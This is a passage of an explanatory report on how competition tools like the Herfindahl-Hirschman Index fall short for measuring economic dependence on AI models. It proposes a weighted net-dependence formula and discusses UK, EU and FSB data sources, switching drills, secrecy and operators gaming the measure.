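Competition authorities can examine any industry, unlike financial supervisors, who are limited to finance and its suppliers. Competition authorities also have a standard measure of how few suppliers a market has, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which American merger guidelines have used since 1982. A regulator could use the HHI to limit dependence on one AI system, but economists use it mainly to study prices, and a market's score can stay the same while the harm from a single failure grows many times over.

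To calculate the index, an economist squares each supplier's percentage share and adds the results. For an illustrative market with four suppliers:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 here. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Squaring the market shares gives big suppliers extra weight, so the largest one here, with 40 percent of sales, contributes more than half of the index.

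But the index does not show the largest share. If one supplier had 54 percent of a market and 46 others had 1 percent each, the HHI would be 2,962, almost the same as before. Yet the failure of the biggest supplier would remove 54 percent of supply instead of 40. A cap limits the largest share, so the two markets are quite different for that purpose.

### The thresholds for mergers

American agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30 percent of the market, according to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. The companies can try to prove otherwise. A merger between suppliers with a and b percent of the market raises the index by 2ab. In the example above, even a merger of the two smallest suppliers would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points, so the agencies would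 presume that it harms competition.

The agencies relaxed these thresholds in 2010 and restored them in 2023. The 2023 guidelines still shape American merger reviews, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide updated in July.

The European Commission instead uses its thresholds to identify mergers that are unlikely to cause concern. On 7 December 2026, it adopted new guidelines for mergers notified after 1 January 2027 (EUbusiness, *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities*, 2026). They replace the 2004 and 2008 guidelines. The table compares the 2004 thresholds for mergers between competitors (Reed Smith, *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines*) with those in the 2026 draft (Mondaq, *A new playbook for M&A in the EU*).

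| Concern unlikely if | 2004 guidelines | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Combined share is below 25% | Yes | Yes |
| HHI is below 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| HHI is 1,000 to 2,000 and rises by less than 250 | Yes | Yes |
| HHI is above 2,000 and rises by less than 150 | Yes | No |
| Combined share is below 50% and HHI rises by less than 150 | No | Yes |

In the draft, the figures are only indicative, and the Commission can object even to a merger that passes them. EUR-Lex's *Guidelines on the assessment of horizontal mergers*, an official summary of the 2004 rules, says that the change in the index is more useful than its level because the change reflects the effect of the merger itself.

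These thresholds apply when companies merge and do not cap a company's size, so a provider that wins 70 percent of the market by attracting customers triggers none of them. Competition law may then restrict how the provider behaves, but does not make its size illegal.

### Why the index is about prices

The HHI has a basis in economic theory. In a standard model, companies sell identical products and each decides how much to sell. The average gap between price and cost, as a share of the price, is then

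average margin = H / e

H is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If e is 2 (an illustrative value), the four-supplier market has an average margin of 0.3 / 2, or 15 percent. A market with ten equal suppliers would have an average margin of 5 percent. Real markets rarely fit the model exactly, but it explains why authorities worry when the index rises.

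Authorities now look beyond price. The EU draft defines market power to include the ability to reduce quality, choice, innovation or resilience below competitive levels, according to Skadden's *EC’s Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026). This could help an authority oppose a merger that would make supply less reliable, but the concentration index is still calculated only from market shares. Those shares don't show how reliable a supplier is, since a monopolist can overcharge every hospital in a country without ever having an outage, and a cheap supplier in a competitive market can be down for a week.

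### Hidden layers

Suppose three companies each supply discharge software to a third of a country's hospitals. The HHI for this software is 3,333. If all three products run on Alder 4, the invented model from the earlier examples, the HHI for the underlying model is 10,000, and withdrawing Alder 4 stops all three products.

An authority that studied the market for AI models might also miss hospitals' dependence on a single model. If four models had equal sales across the whole economy, the market would score 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, even if every hospital relied on the same one.

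### Many sectors

The index also treats each market separately. Suppose eight equally important sectors each divide their work evenly between four AI systems. The four may be the same in every sector, or each sector may have its own four. The table assumes that each system fails on 1 percent of days, independently of the others, and that nobody has a fallback.

| | Same four systems everywhere | Four different systems in each sector |
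|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 4 | 32 |
| HHI in each sector | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Loss when one system fails | A quarter of all eight sectors | A quarter of one sector |
| Days with at least one failure | 3.9% | 27.5% |
| Average share of work lost | 1% | 1% |

Sharing four systems makes failures about seven times rarer but eight times larger, and the average loss is the same. A company that cared only about its own average loss would have no reason to prefer either arrangement. The public has reason to prefer smaller, more frequent failures because they leave other services working and repair crews free to help, while a failure across eight sectors may not.

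Treating all eight sectors as one market would distinguish the two cases, because the HHI would be 2,500 for the shared systems and about 313 for the separate ones. But this would first require deciding how many hospital discharges are as important as a million card payments. A competition authority does not need to make that comparison, since buyers would never substitute one service for the other.

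### Which products belong to the market

Every market share depends on what the authority includes in the market. Older US Department of Justice guidelines define a market as one in which sellers could exercise market power if they acted together. If customers would switch to another product when prices rose, the authority has to include that product too.

If five providers each have 20 percent of a country's sales of AI models, the HHI is 2,000. If only two of them have the approvals that hospitals require, and one serves 90 percent of hospitals while the other serves 10 percent, the HHI for hospital models alone is 90² + 10², or 8,200. The wider market may still be the right one for studying prices, if the other three providers could get approval within a year and that threat keeps prices down. But those three could not replace a hospital's model if it failed before they were approved.

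The Pentagon could choose among several companies' models, but until shortly before its order against Anthropic, only Claude could run in its classified cloud. When assessing the risk of an outage there, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) was in effect 10,000, the value for a market with a single supplier.

Concentration measures also miss dependence between layers, because each measure covers a single market. A market groups products that can replace one another, such as two clouds or two models. A cloud and the model that runs on it are complements, meaning that customers need both, so they belong to different markets. Many failures spread from one complement to another, and therefore from one market to another.

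### Revenue and ease of switching

Authorities often calculate shares from revenue, which is a poor measure of how urgently a service is needed. Suppose the four suppliers with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of revenue also check card payments for fraud, and that the smallest checks 80 percent of payments while the others check 10, 5 and 5 percent. The HHI is 3,000 by revenue but 6,550 by payments checked. A 30 percent cap on revenue share would restrict the largest supplier but not the smallest, whose failure would stop most payments.

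Market shares also leave out fallbacks. Suppose one provider serves 60 percent of a sector and four others serve 10 percent each, for an HHI of 4,000. If the largest provider's customers have tested fallbacks for three quarters of their work, its failure would stop 15 percent of the sector's activity. A second sector is split equally among four providers, so its HHI is only 2,500, but its operators have no fallbacks, and the failure of any one provider would stop 25 percent of its activity.

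If a provider with 45 percent of the market bought one with 1 percent, the HHI would rise by only 90 points, too little for the American presumption and within the limits of the EU draft. Yet the smaller provider might be the emergency backup for most of the country's hospitals. Merger reviewers might notice this, because they consider how easily customers can switch and whether new suppliers could enter. But they would have to learn it from the hospitals, since an unused backup earns little revenue.

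### Shared owners

The HHI counts two suppliers as independent even if the same investors own shares in both. Economists correct for this with the modified HHI, which adds a term for each pair of competitors. If both companies in a pair give the same weight to each other's profits, the term is

2 × w × a × b

where a and b are their market shares and w is the weight, from 0 for ignoring a rival's profits to 1 for valuing them as much as one's own. With w at 1, the term equals the effect of a full merger. If the suppliers with 40 and 30 percent in the original example had a w of 0.1, the index would rise by 240 points, to 3,240.

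Nobody can observe w directly. O'Brien and Salop's *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000) derives it from who owns and controls each company, which can give odd results. Suppose one fund owns 10 percent of both companies and votes are proportional to shares. If one other investor owns the rest of the first company and another owns the rest of the second, w is about 0.01. If thousands of small shareholders own the rest of each company instead, w is close to 1, nearly the value for a full merger, even though the fund has only a tenth of the votes.

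The best-known test concerns airlines, many of which have the same large investment funds as shareholders. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that shared ownership raised US air fares by about 3 to 7 percent. Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues (2017) found no such effect with different methods. The modified HHI includes the airlines' market shares, which change for many reasons that also affect fares. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) concluded that these shares, rather than the ownership data, produced the link with prices. Azar and colleagues defend their result, and the dispute is unresolved.

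Its outcome would matter for the price of AI because some investors hold stakes in competing providers. Microsoft, already a major shareholder in OpenAI, said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* reports that the EU draft includes a framework for minority shareholdings, so European reviewers may pay more attention to such stakes.

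The commercial agreements that come with an investment are a more direct danger than shared shareholders, who do not by themselves make two models fail together. In the same deal, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, whose cloud also runs OpenAI's models. An outage in that cloud could affect both providers, but the modified HHI would not reflect this risk because it measures incentives to compete.

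### Failures that happen together

The HHI does provide some information about failures. If all suppliers are equally likely to fail and they fail independently, the HHI is proportional to the variance of the share of supply lost each day, which measures how widely daily losses vary around their average. Under these conditions, having more and smaller suppliers makes service steadier, as supporters of a cap would hope.

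Correlated failure weakens this relationship. If p is each supplier's chance of failing and r is the correlation between any two suppliers' failures, then

variance of the share lost = p(1 − p) × [H + r(1 − H)]

The four-supplier market has an H of 0.3. If r is 0, the term in square brackets is 0.3. If r is 0.5, the term is 0.65, so losses vary as much as they would with independent suppliers and an HHI of 6,500, equivalent to about 1.5 equal-sized suppliers. If r is 1, losses vary as much as they would under a monopoly, regardless of the number of suppliers.

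The ordinary Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is a reasonable guide when a provider withdraws a model for its own reasons, because the correlation between different providers' failures (r) may then be close to 0. It is less reliable for wrong answers, which models from different companies often share.

### How Britain measured cloud concentration

Most AI systems depend on cloud services, which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). The investigation covered infrastructure (rented processing, storage and networks) and platforms (which developers use to build and run applications). British customers spent £10.5 billion on the two in 2024. The CMA defined the markets as covering the UK and the European Economic Area, and published market shares as ranges.

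| Provider | Infrastructure, 2024 | Platforms, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

These ranges put the HHI for infrastructure between about 1,800 and 3,400, so even the lowest possible figure is slightly above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The HHI for platforms is between about 500 and 1,800, but the CMA noted that the many smaller platform companies rely on infrastructure services. A customer who switches platform companies may therefore stay on the same cloud, which is a real-market example of the hidden layers problem.

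The telecoms regulator, Ofcom, had earlier calculated shares from revenue in its *Cloud services market study annexes*. The CMA's *Provisional decision report* added shares of capacity and of new business, which help predict whether the leaders will stay ahead. AWS's estimated share of infrastructure was 40 to 50 percent in the provisional findings, according to Lewis Silkin's *Tomorrow's outlook cloudy with a chance of savings* (2025), and 30 to 40 percent in the final decision. AWS would therefore have exceeded a 40 percent cap under the provisional estimate but not under the final one.

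The CMA concluded that competition was not working well. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years. To illustrate the stakes, the CMA calculated that prices 5 percent too high would cost British customers about £500 million a year. It expected more competition to bring better prices, more switching and possibly higher quality and innovation. It did not estimate what an outage at either company would cost.

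The findings on switching are more useful than the market shares for judging dependence. Fewer than 1 percent of customers change cloud provider each year. Large customers often use several clouds but still spend most of their money with one. Some customers may stay because they are satisfied, but the CMA also found barriers to switching, including fees for moving data out, incompatible features and staff who know only one provider's system. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms for its own software put AWS and Google at a disadvantage.

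The CMA found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers and that few customers chose a provider for its AI. These findings may no longer hold, because the evidence dates from 2025 or earlier and the CMA expected AI to become more important to customers.

### What followed the decision

The investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA write conduct rules specific to each company. The CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments on cloud and planned to investigate only Microsoft's productivity software, according to *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* by the law firm Steptoe. Steptoe considered this proportionate because cloud has several major suppliers and no monopolist. *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud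 dominance*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, argued that big technology companies often find ways around regulators' directives and that the CMA needed enforceable commitments.

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software. It has until 13 February 2027 to decide, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Ingham's *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (2026) reports that the CMA pointed to barriers to switching and is examining how Microsoft bundles its products and how rivals to its AI assistant, Copilot, can compete. The CMA may also make it easier for other developers to connect their products to Microsoft's software, according to Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026).

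If easier connections let another company's assistant read the same documents and calendars as Copilot, an organisation that lost Copilot could replace it much sooner. But the proposal does not cover AWS or cloud infrastructure, so any improvement there depends on the voluntary commitments.

### What antitrust can still contribute

Remedies that make switching easier can reduce the harm from a failure without changing anyone's market share. Suppose that 60 of a country's 100 equal-sized hospitals use one provider's model, and only 6 of those 60 could move to another model before patients suffered. A failure would stop the work that relies on the model at 54 hospitals. If common technical standards let 45 of the 60 move in time, that number would fall to 15. The HHI would not change, so a regulator who watched only that index would think the remedy had failed.

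The cloud remedies would help less with AI models than with stored data. An operator usually keeps its own records and sends a model only the text it needs, so fees for moving data are probably a minor obstacle. Testing the new model, adapting the software around it and getting approvals take longer than moving data, as the Pentagon found. Even if a competition authority required compatible connections, a hospital would still have to test the new model itself.

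Merger control can keep a possible second supplier from disappearing. The new EU guidelines could make this easier or harder, because they recognise resilience as a factor in competition but also give more support to mergers that help companies grow. Suppose two European model providers with 6 and 4 percent of the market want to merge. The HHI would rise by only 48 points. The merged company might become the first European provider able to take over from an American one during an outage, or hospitals might lose one of their two alternatives. To predict which would happen, the Commission would need to know how much spare capacity each provider has and which operators have tested its models.

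Competition authorities can compel companies in any sector to hand over such facts. The CMA obtained data on revenue, capacity and new customers that no outsider could have assembled. But these investigations are slow. Ofcom referred the cloud market to the CMA in October 2023, the CMA reached its decision 21 months later, and the narrower case on Microsoft's software may last until February 2027. Over the same period, AI providers released and retired several generations of models.

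## How could dependence on an AI system be measured?

A regulator could measure dependence on an AI system by estimating how much critical activity would stop if the system disappeared. Market shares do not show this, because they leave out what customers use the system for and whether they have a fallback. The calculation is simple arithmetic, but reliable numbers are much harder to get because operators, software suppliers and providers each hold a different part of the information.

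### Building the measure

The regulator first lists critical functions. Each should be a countable activity, such as card payments, hospital discharges or emergency calls. "Banking" is too broad, because a bank may use a model for nearly all its fraud checks and for none of its cash machines. British financial firms already have suitable lists, since they must identify their important business services. Other sectors may have to draw up their own.

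The regulator then finds out which AI systems each function uses, including models inside purchased products. To count indirect use, it multiplies the shares at each step. Suppose half of a country's hospital discharges go through one software product, which sends 80 percent of its requests to Alder 4, the invented model from earlier examples. Alder 4 then handles 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, of all discharges through that product. If hospitals' own tools use it for another 10 percent of discharges, the total is 50 percent.

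Unlike market shares, these shares can add up to more than 100 percent. If a bank releases each payment only after two models approve it, losing either model stops all payments, so the bank depends on each model for 100 percent of its payments. If one approval is enough, each model is a fallback for the other.

Next, the regulator gives each function a weight based on how much harm an interruption would cause, so that the weights add up to 1. It could consider how many people would suffer, how soon, and which other services need the function. This step requires judgement, but the regulator can reduce the effect of a poor judgement by repeating the calculation with other weights. If the same AI system ranks highest each time, the exact weights matter little.

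Finally, operators test what survives. Each one cuts off the AI system in a drill and records how much of the work its fallback restores within the tolerable outage. A plan that nobody has tested counts as zero. The result for an AI system s is

net dependence on s = Σ w_f × a_fs × (1 − r_f)

The sum is over all critical functions f, where w_f is the function's weight, a_fs is the share of its volume that uses system s, and r_f is the share of that work that a tested fallback restores in time. Without the last term, the sum gives gross dependence. Both sums range from 0 to 1.

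This formula combines ideas from existing rules, such as Europe's supplier registers, Britain's impact tolerances and Australia's minimum service levels, but no regulator uses it. Shelby proposes something similar in words, sorting a firm's AI components into four tiers by how critical they are and whether the firm has a fallback. Critical components with no fallback belong in the top tier, which calls for the board's attention and a plan for leaving the provider. Critical components with a fallback belong in the second tier, and the firm has to rehearse switching to the fallback. The bottom two tiers contain less critical components, which the firm mainly has to watch in case they become critical.

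Shelby does not turn the tiers into a number. He suggests that future work develop a score for the time and effort of replacing a component, and he calls the link between one firm's assessment and the whole sector's exposure an open problem.

### A payments example

The table applies the formula to a country's card payments, using invented numbers. Authorisation means approving a payment at the till, and disputes are customers' complaints about payments they want refunded or did not make.

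| Function | Weight (w) | Share using Alder (a) | Share restored (r) | Gross (w × a) | Net (w × a × (1 − r)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Fraud screening | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Disputes | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Authorisation contributes most to gross dependence and least to net dependence, because banks can restore nearly all of it. Disputes have the smallest weight but contribute more than half of net dependence, because nobody has kept a way to handle them without Alder.

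The more effective remedy depends on which total is being reduced. If a cap on gross dependence made banks halve Alder's share of authorisation, gross dependence would fall from 0.72 to 0.57, but net dependence would fall only from 0.33 to 0.315. If banks instead trained enough staff to handle half of the disputes, net dependence would fall to 0.24 and gross dependence would not change.

The net dependence of 0.33 is an index of lost activity, not the share of card payments that would fail. Authorisation would fail for only 6 percent of card payments (0.6 × 0.1). The index changes with the weights, and would be 0.45 if all three functions had equal weight.

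The total also changes with the length of the outage. The table assumes that Alder is unavailable for longer than customers can wait for any of the three functions. If disputes can wait two weeks and Alder returns after a day, that row contributes nothing and the total falls to 0.15. If the outage lasts several months, tired staff might restore only 70 percent of authorisation and 20 percent of fraud screening, which would raise the total to 0.46. A regulator should therefore publish at least two figures, one for a short outage and one for a permanent withdrawal.

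### How close official indicators come

The most detailed official list of indicators for finance is probably the one in the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Several of its indicators correspond to parts of the formula:

| Part of the measure | Indicators on the FSB's list |
|---|---|
| Which functions matter (w) | Registers of critical AI services, AI suppliers named in banks' recovery plans |
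| How much work uses a system (a) | Critical services that rest on one provider, exposure to AI services from particular countries |
| Indirect use (also a) | Share of purchased business software that relies on AI |
| What a fallback restores (r) | Cost and time of switching, number of competing providers |

The FSB also suggests adding up the assets of all financial firms whose critical operations use outside AI. This measure has the same weakness as the EU's 10 percent asset test, since it counts a bank's whole balance sheet. The FSB does not combine its indicators into one figure or propose a limit.

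Authorities collect little of this so far. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Many authorities asked firms about outside AI suppliers. Only a few tried to assess how critical the services were, usually from the firms' own ratings, and the FSB found little evidence that anyone examined in depth how easily firms could replace those services. Financial authorities in 2025 therefore had rough information about a, less about w and almost none about r, the number that separates gross from net dependence.

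British work has also examined this dependence but has not put a number on it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial firms. The Bank and the FCA also run a consortium of outside experts, whose group on concentration asked members' professional contacts about their AI suppliers. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), the answers suggested that firms had few alternatives for models and computing power. A survey of acquaintances is weak evidence about the whole sector, but the group seems right to have mainly requested a shared understanding of which firms rely on which providers.

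### When everyone has the same fallback

A drill by one operator can show that its fallback works, but not that it would work if every operator needed it at once. Suppose one provider does 60 percent of a sector's AI work and another does 25 percent. If the larger one fails and all its users move to the smaller one, the smaller one's load rises from 25 to 85 percent of the sector's work, 3.4 times its usual level. Every user may have passed its own drill, because each tested the switch while the others were still using the larger provider.

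The regulator can correct for this by multiplying each tested r by the share of the arriving work that the fallback has room for. If the smaller provider can take on 20 more points of work, it has room for a third of the 60 that arrive. If the fallbacks in the payments example faced the same shortage, banks would restore 30 percent of authorisation instead of 90, and about 17 percent of fraud screening instead of 50. Net dependence would be 0.59 rather than 0.33, even though every bank had reported truthfully.

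The FSB's indicators include the number of competing providers but not their spare capacity, so they would miss this problem. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* for October 2025 do mention the general risk, listing capacity constraints among five risks from the way the AI industry works.

Spare capacity is difficult to verify because a provider may sell several customers the right to use the same emergency servers, expecting that they won't all need them at once. The regulator would have to add up these promises and compare the total with the servers that exist. Backup staff can be overcommitted too. If 20 banks plan to hire temporary staff from the same agency, each plan may look sound, but the agency can't send the same people to all of them.

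A fallback can also depend on the system that has failed. If a bank's backup fraud checker comes from another company but also runs on Alder, the backup's r is zero when Alder fails, although it may be high when only the bank's main checker fails. The regulator therefore has to trace the suppliers of fallbacks as carefully as those of the systems in daily use.

### Knock-on effects

The formula treats each function as separate, so it understates the loss when one function depends on another. In the payments example, fraud screening would stop for 40 percent of payments (0.8 × 0.5). If banks refuse to authorise any payment without a fraud check, authorisation also fails for at least 40 percent of payments instead of 6 percent. This raises the authorisation row's contribution from 0.03 to at least 0.20, and net dependence from 0.33 to at least 0.50.

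#### DebtRank

Economists have studied similar effects among banks, where one bank's losses can weaken those that lent to it. DebtRank, which Stefano Battiston and colleagues published in 2012, estimates how far such trouble would spread. It gives each bank a level of distress from 0, meaning healthy, to 1, meaning default. If bank A's default would wipe out half of bank B's capital, the link from A to B has a strength of 0.5. At each step,

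new distress of B = old distress of B + Σ (strength of link × distress of the bank at its other end)

The sum covers only the banks that have just become distressed, and the result cannot exceed 1. Each bank passes on its distress only once, so the same loss does not circulate among banks that have lent to one another. When distress stops spreading, DebtRank weights each bank's distress by its economic importance, adds up the results and subtracts the initial shock.

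Battiston and colleagues applied this to the US Federal Reserve's emergency loans of 2008 to 2010. They found a tightly connected group of 22 institutions, each of which had become important to the whole system at the peak of the crisis. Size alone would not have shown this, because a medium-sized bank can do great harm if its lenders are fragile.

The same method can trace how an AI failure would spread between services. In this example with invented numbers, losing Alder would stop 40 percent of a country's telephone service even after fallbacks take over, but would not directly affect payments or hospitals. A complete telephone failure would stop 50 percent of payments and 30 percent of hospital work, and a complete payments failure would stop 25 percent of hospital work.

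| Function | Weight | Lost directly | After the telephone failure spreads | After the payments failure spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones | 0.2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Payments | 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Hospitals | 0.3 | 0% | 12% | 17% |
| Weighted total | | 8% | 21.6% | 23.1% |

Net dependence on Alder is 0.08, but the total loss is almost three times as large. A regulator that looked only at payments and hospitals would have found no dependence.

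The least reliable inputs to this method are the strengths of the links. For banks, they are calculated from loans and capital, which accountants record, but nobody keeps comparable figures for how much hospital work stops when telephones fail. Past outages are an uncertain guide, because a telephone company and a hospital that failed together may both have lost the same AI model, even if the hospital did not depend on the telephones.

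DebtRank also assumes that harm grows in proportion to distress, and it ignores time. A hospital with a diesel generator may lose nothing on the first day of a power cut and almost everything on the third. For services like this, engineers would need a simulation that follows fuel, staff and queues hour by hour. DebtRank is better suited to finding which links to simulate in this detail.

#### Mapping who supplies whom

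Network measures can also identify the companies that a regulator should examine first. Cen and colleagues used software to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, dated November 2022 to October 2026. They then ranked companies by several measures, including the number of direct links a company has and the number of organisations within two steps downstream of it.

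Ranking organisations by their number of supply links can give a different order from ranking them by how many organisations they reach within two steps. OpenAI has 311 supply links with other organisations, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has 140. But Hugging Face reaches 942 organisations within two steps, while OpenAI reaches 852. A regulator that counted only direct customers would underestimate Hugging Face's reach.

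These numbers should not be used as the value of a in the formula, because they measure relationships rather than work and omit private deals. The search also started from 36 large model developers, so it found more of those companies' connections than anyone else's. About 80 percent of the relationships appear in only one document, which makes them hard to check.

### Version, family or provider

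The regulator has to decide what counts as one AI system. Defining it narrowly, as a single version, gives a lower figure for dependence than counting everything the provider sells, because fewer operators use any one version and those that lose it can often switch to another from the same provider. They cannot do this when the whole provider fails.

In this illustration, a sector uses Alder 4 for 30 percent of its critical work, Alder 3 for 20 percent and Cedar, another of Firm P's model families, for 10 percent.

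| What fails | Share of work affected | Share restored | Net dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version Alder 4 | 30% | 90% | 0.03 |
| The Alder family | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| The provider, Firm P | 60% | 30% | 0.42 |

All three figures are correct. The first would have been the relevant one when Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 but kept its older models running. The last would matter if Firm P went bankrupt or a government banned all its products, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's. A regulator should therefore collect data by version, because it can add versions up into families and providers later but cannot divide a provider's total into versions if nobody recorded them.

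If a developer of open models closes, operators can keep running their copies, so a measure of dependence on that developer overstates the immediate loss. But a security flaw in an open model may affect every copy, as well as versions that other companies have adapted from it. A measure of exposure to such flaws therefore needs to count the original model and all versions derived from it together, whoever sells them.

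#### The AI Act's count of business users

The EU's AI Act already uses a simple measure of a model's reach, the number of registered business users who have access to it. Under the Act, the European Commission can decide that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks, and the provider must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. One criterion is the model's impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes to be high if the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

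A provider can easily check this number in its customer records. But the number is a crude measure of dependence, because it counts every business that has access to a model, whether or not the business uses it for anything important. Suppose 12,000 hairdressers have accounts for Alder, while Birch has only three business customers, whose software runs in every hospital in Europe. Alder exceeds the threshold and Birch falls far short of it, although losing Birch would be much worse.

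The count also depends on what the Commission treats as one model. If 6,000 businesses use Alder 3 and another 6,000 use Alder 4, neither reaches 10,000 when the two are counted separately. The threshold would work better as a trigger for collecting data than as a measure of dependence. A regulator could require providers that pass it to report which critical sectors their customers work in, and could ask the same of smaller providers that sell to hospital software companies.

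### Where the data would come from

No single source supplies all the numbers in the formula.

| Source | What it can supply | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' registers | Functions, direct suppliers, fallbacks | Models inside purchased products |
| Providers' usage logs | Amount of work done by each version | The purpose of the work, customers of resellers |
| Software inventories | Models inside products | Amount of use, later changes |
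| Switching drills | Share restored and time taken | Crowding, if operators test alone |

#### Registers and usage logs

Registers are useful only if operators fill them in consistently. The FSB reports that some firms classify an outside model they have modified as a third-party model, while others call it internally developed. A bank could therefore report no outside dependence even though it rents the underlying model. Registers should ask for the model's original developer and version, even if the operator has modified it.

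According to the FSB, surveys generally leave out AI providers, and monitoring is difficult because many providers are outside financial supervisors' authority. This is a serious gap because providers know exactly how many requests each version handles. However, they often don't know whether a request supports a critical function such as payments, and reading customers' text to find out would raise privacy problems. Operators could instead label each request with a short code for the function it serves. The provider could then count requests by code without reading them, and a reseller could pass the code along.

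#### Software inventories

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Organisations use them to quickly find which products contain a faulty component. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models. If hospital software companies had to supply these lists, a regulator could search them for every product that contains Alder.

An inventory describes a product as it was when the inventory was written. If the product calls a model over the internet, the supplier can replace the model without sending customers anything new. A product may also be set to use "the latest Alder" rather than a fixed version, so its model changes when Firm P releases a new version. Suppliers would have to record in the inventory how the product's model is selected and update the inventory after each change.

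The technology industry supports part of this. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) recommends that technology providers be more transparent and that financial firms do more to map their dependencies and plan for substitutes. But recommendations aren't binding, and a small hospital has little power to make a software company disclose a supplier it prefers to keep secret.

#### Switching drills and real outages

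In a switching drill, an operator blocks its own access to a model and measures what happens. For example, if a bank redirects 10,000 payments from Alder to Birch and 8,000 of them get a decision within the tolerable outage of 15 minutes, that suggests an r of 0.8. The bank should also include some payments it already knows are fraudulent. If Birch approves most of them, the fallback has failed even though the service is running. Shelby recommends such checks to detect when an AI system's answers are getting worse, and they work equally well in drills.

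Supervisors have begun planning tests that include AI failures. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told MPs that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests of the financial system (Breeden, 2026, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Financial Stability Board (FSB) consulted until 22 July on sound practices for AI in finance (FSB, 2026). According to Linklaters, the draft asks firms to include AI risks in their tests and to manage their reliance on outside suppliers. The FSB does not intend it as an international standard.

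Tests should also cover a shutdown in which nothing has malfunctioned. UK Finance, which represents British banks, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once. The Fable 5 withdrawal was much like this, and a test that simulates only hackers or broken servers could miss this kind of disruption.

Many operators would have to switch to their backup provider during the same drill to show whether it could serve them all at once. Members of the Bank of England's consortium thought that several firms might need to take part in tests of how AI problems spread. They pointed out that some shared errors build up slowly and become visible only when someone compares firms. A joint drill could itself overload the backup provider and interrupt real payments. Operators could reduce this risk by switching a small part of their work and simulating the rest,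 though a simulation will not show every problem that a full load would cause.

Real outages provide evidence of dependence without a staged test. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in share trading, including trading volume. Regulators could study hospitals and payment systems in the same way, by comparing activity in the hours before, during and after an outage. But most outages last only hours, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a permanent withdrawal.

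### Secrecy

The complete data would help an attacker choose targets, for example by showing which hospitals rely on one model and have no fallback. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* models an attacker who chooses between targets. Each additional institution that relies on a shared provider makes that provider more valuable to attack, and above a certain number a rational attacker concentrates on it. Net dependence measures only the size of the loss, but in this model heavy dependence also makes an attack more likely.

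Providers also want to keep their customer lists from competitors. A regulator could publish totals for a sector and keep the details to itself. According to the FSB, just over half of the supervisors that collect data on AI already publish combined results. Totals don't hide the details in a sector with only one or two operators, such as electricity transmission in many countries, so the regulator might have to withhold those figures or combine them with another sector's.

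Operators can calculate a total without showing their figures to anyone. With three banks, for example, each bank splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each bank then publishes only the sum of the three numbers it holds, and the three sums add up to the total. Cryptographers have developed more secure versions of this method. A regulator could use the total to see how much work depends on Alder, but would still need details about individual hospitals to decide which to help first.

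### Gaming

If a rule depended on the measure, operators would have a reason to report favorable numbers. The easiest number to inflate is probably r, because an operator can hold its drill on a quiet Sunday, warn its best staff in advance and report the result as typical. Supervisors could choose the date, give little notice and require the operator to handle a busy day's work.

The choice of unit can also hide dependence. Suppose a bank uses Alder to screen 1 million payments a day, then moves the 500,000 smallest, which make up 2 percent of the total value, to Birch. Alder's share falls from 100 to 50 percent by number of payments, but only to 98 percent by value. The number of payments matters more to shoppers buying food, while value matters more to companies paying one another. A regulator that tracked both would notice when one fell and the other barely changed.

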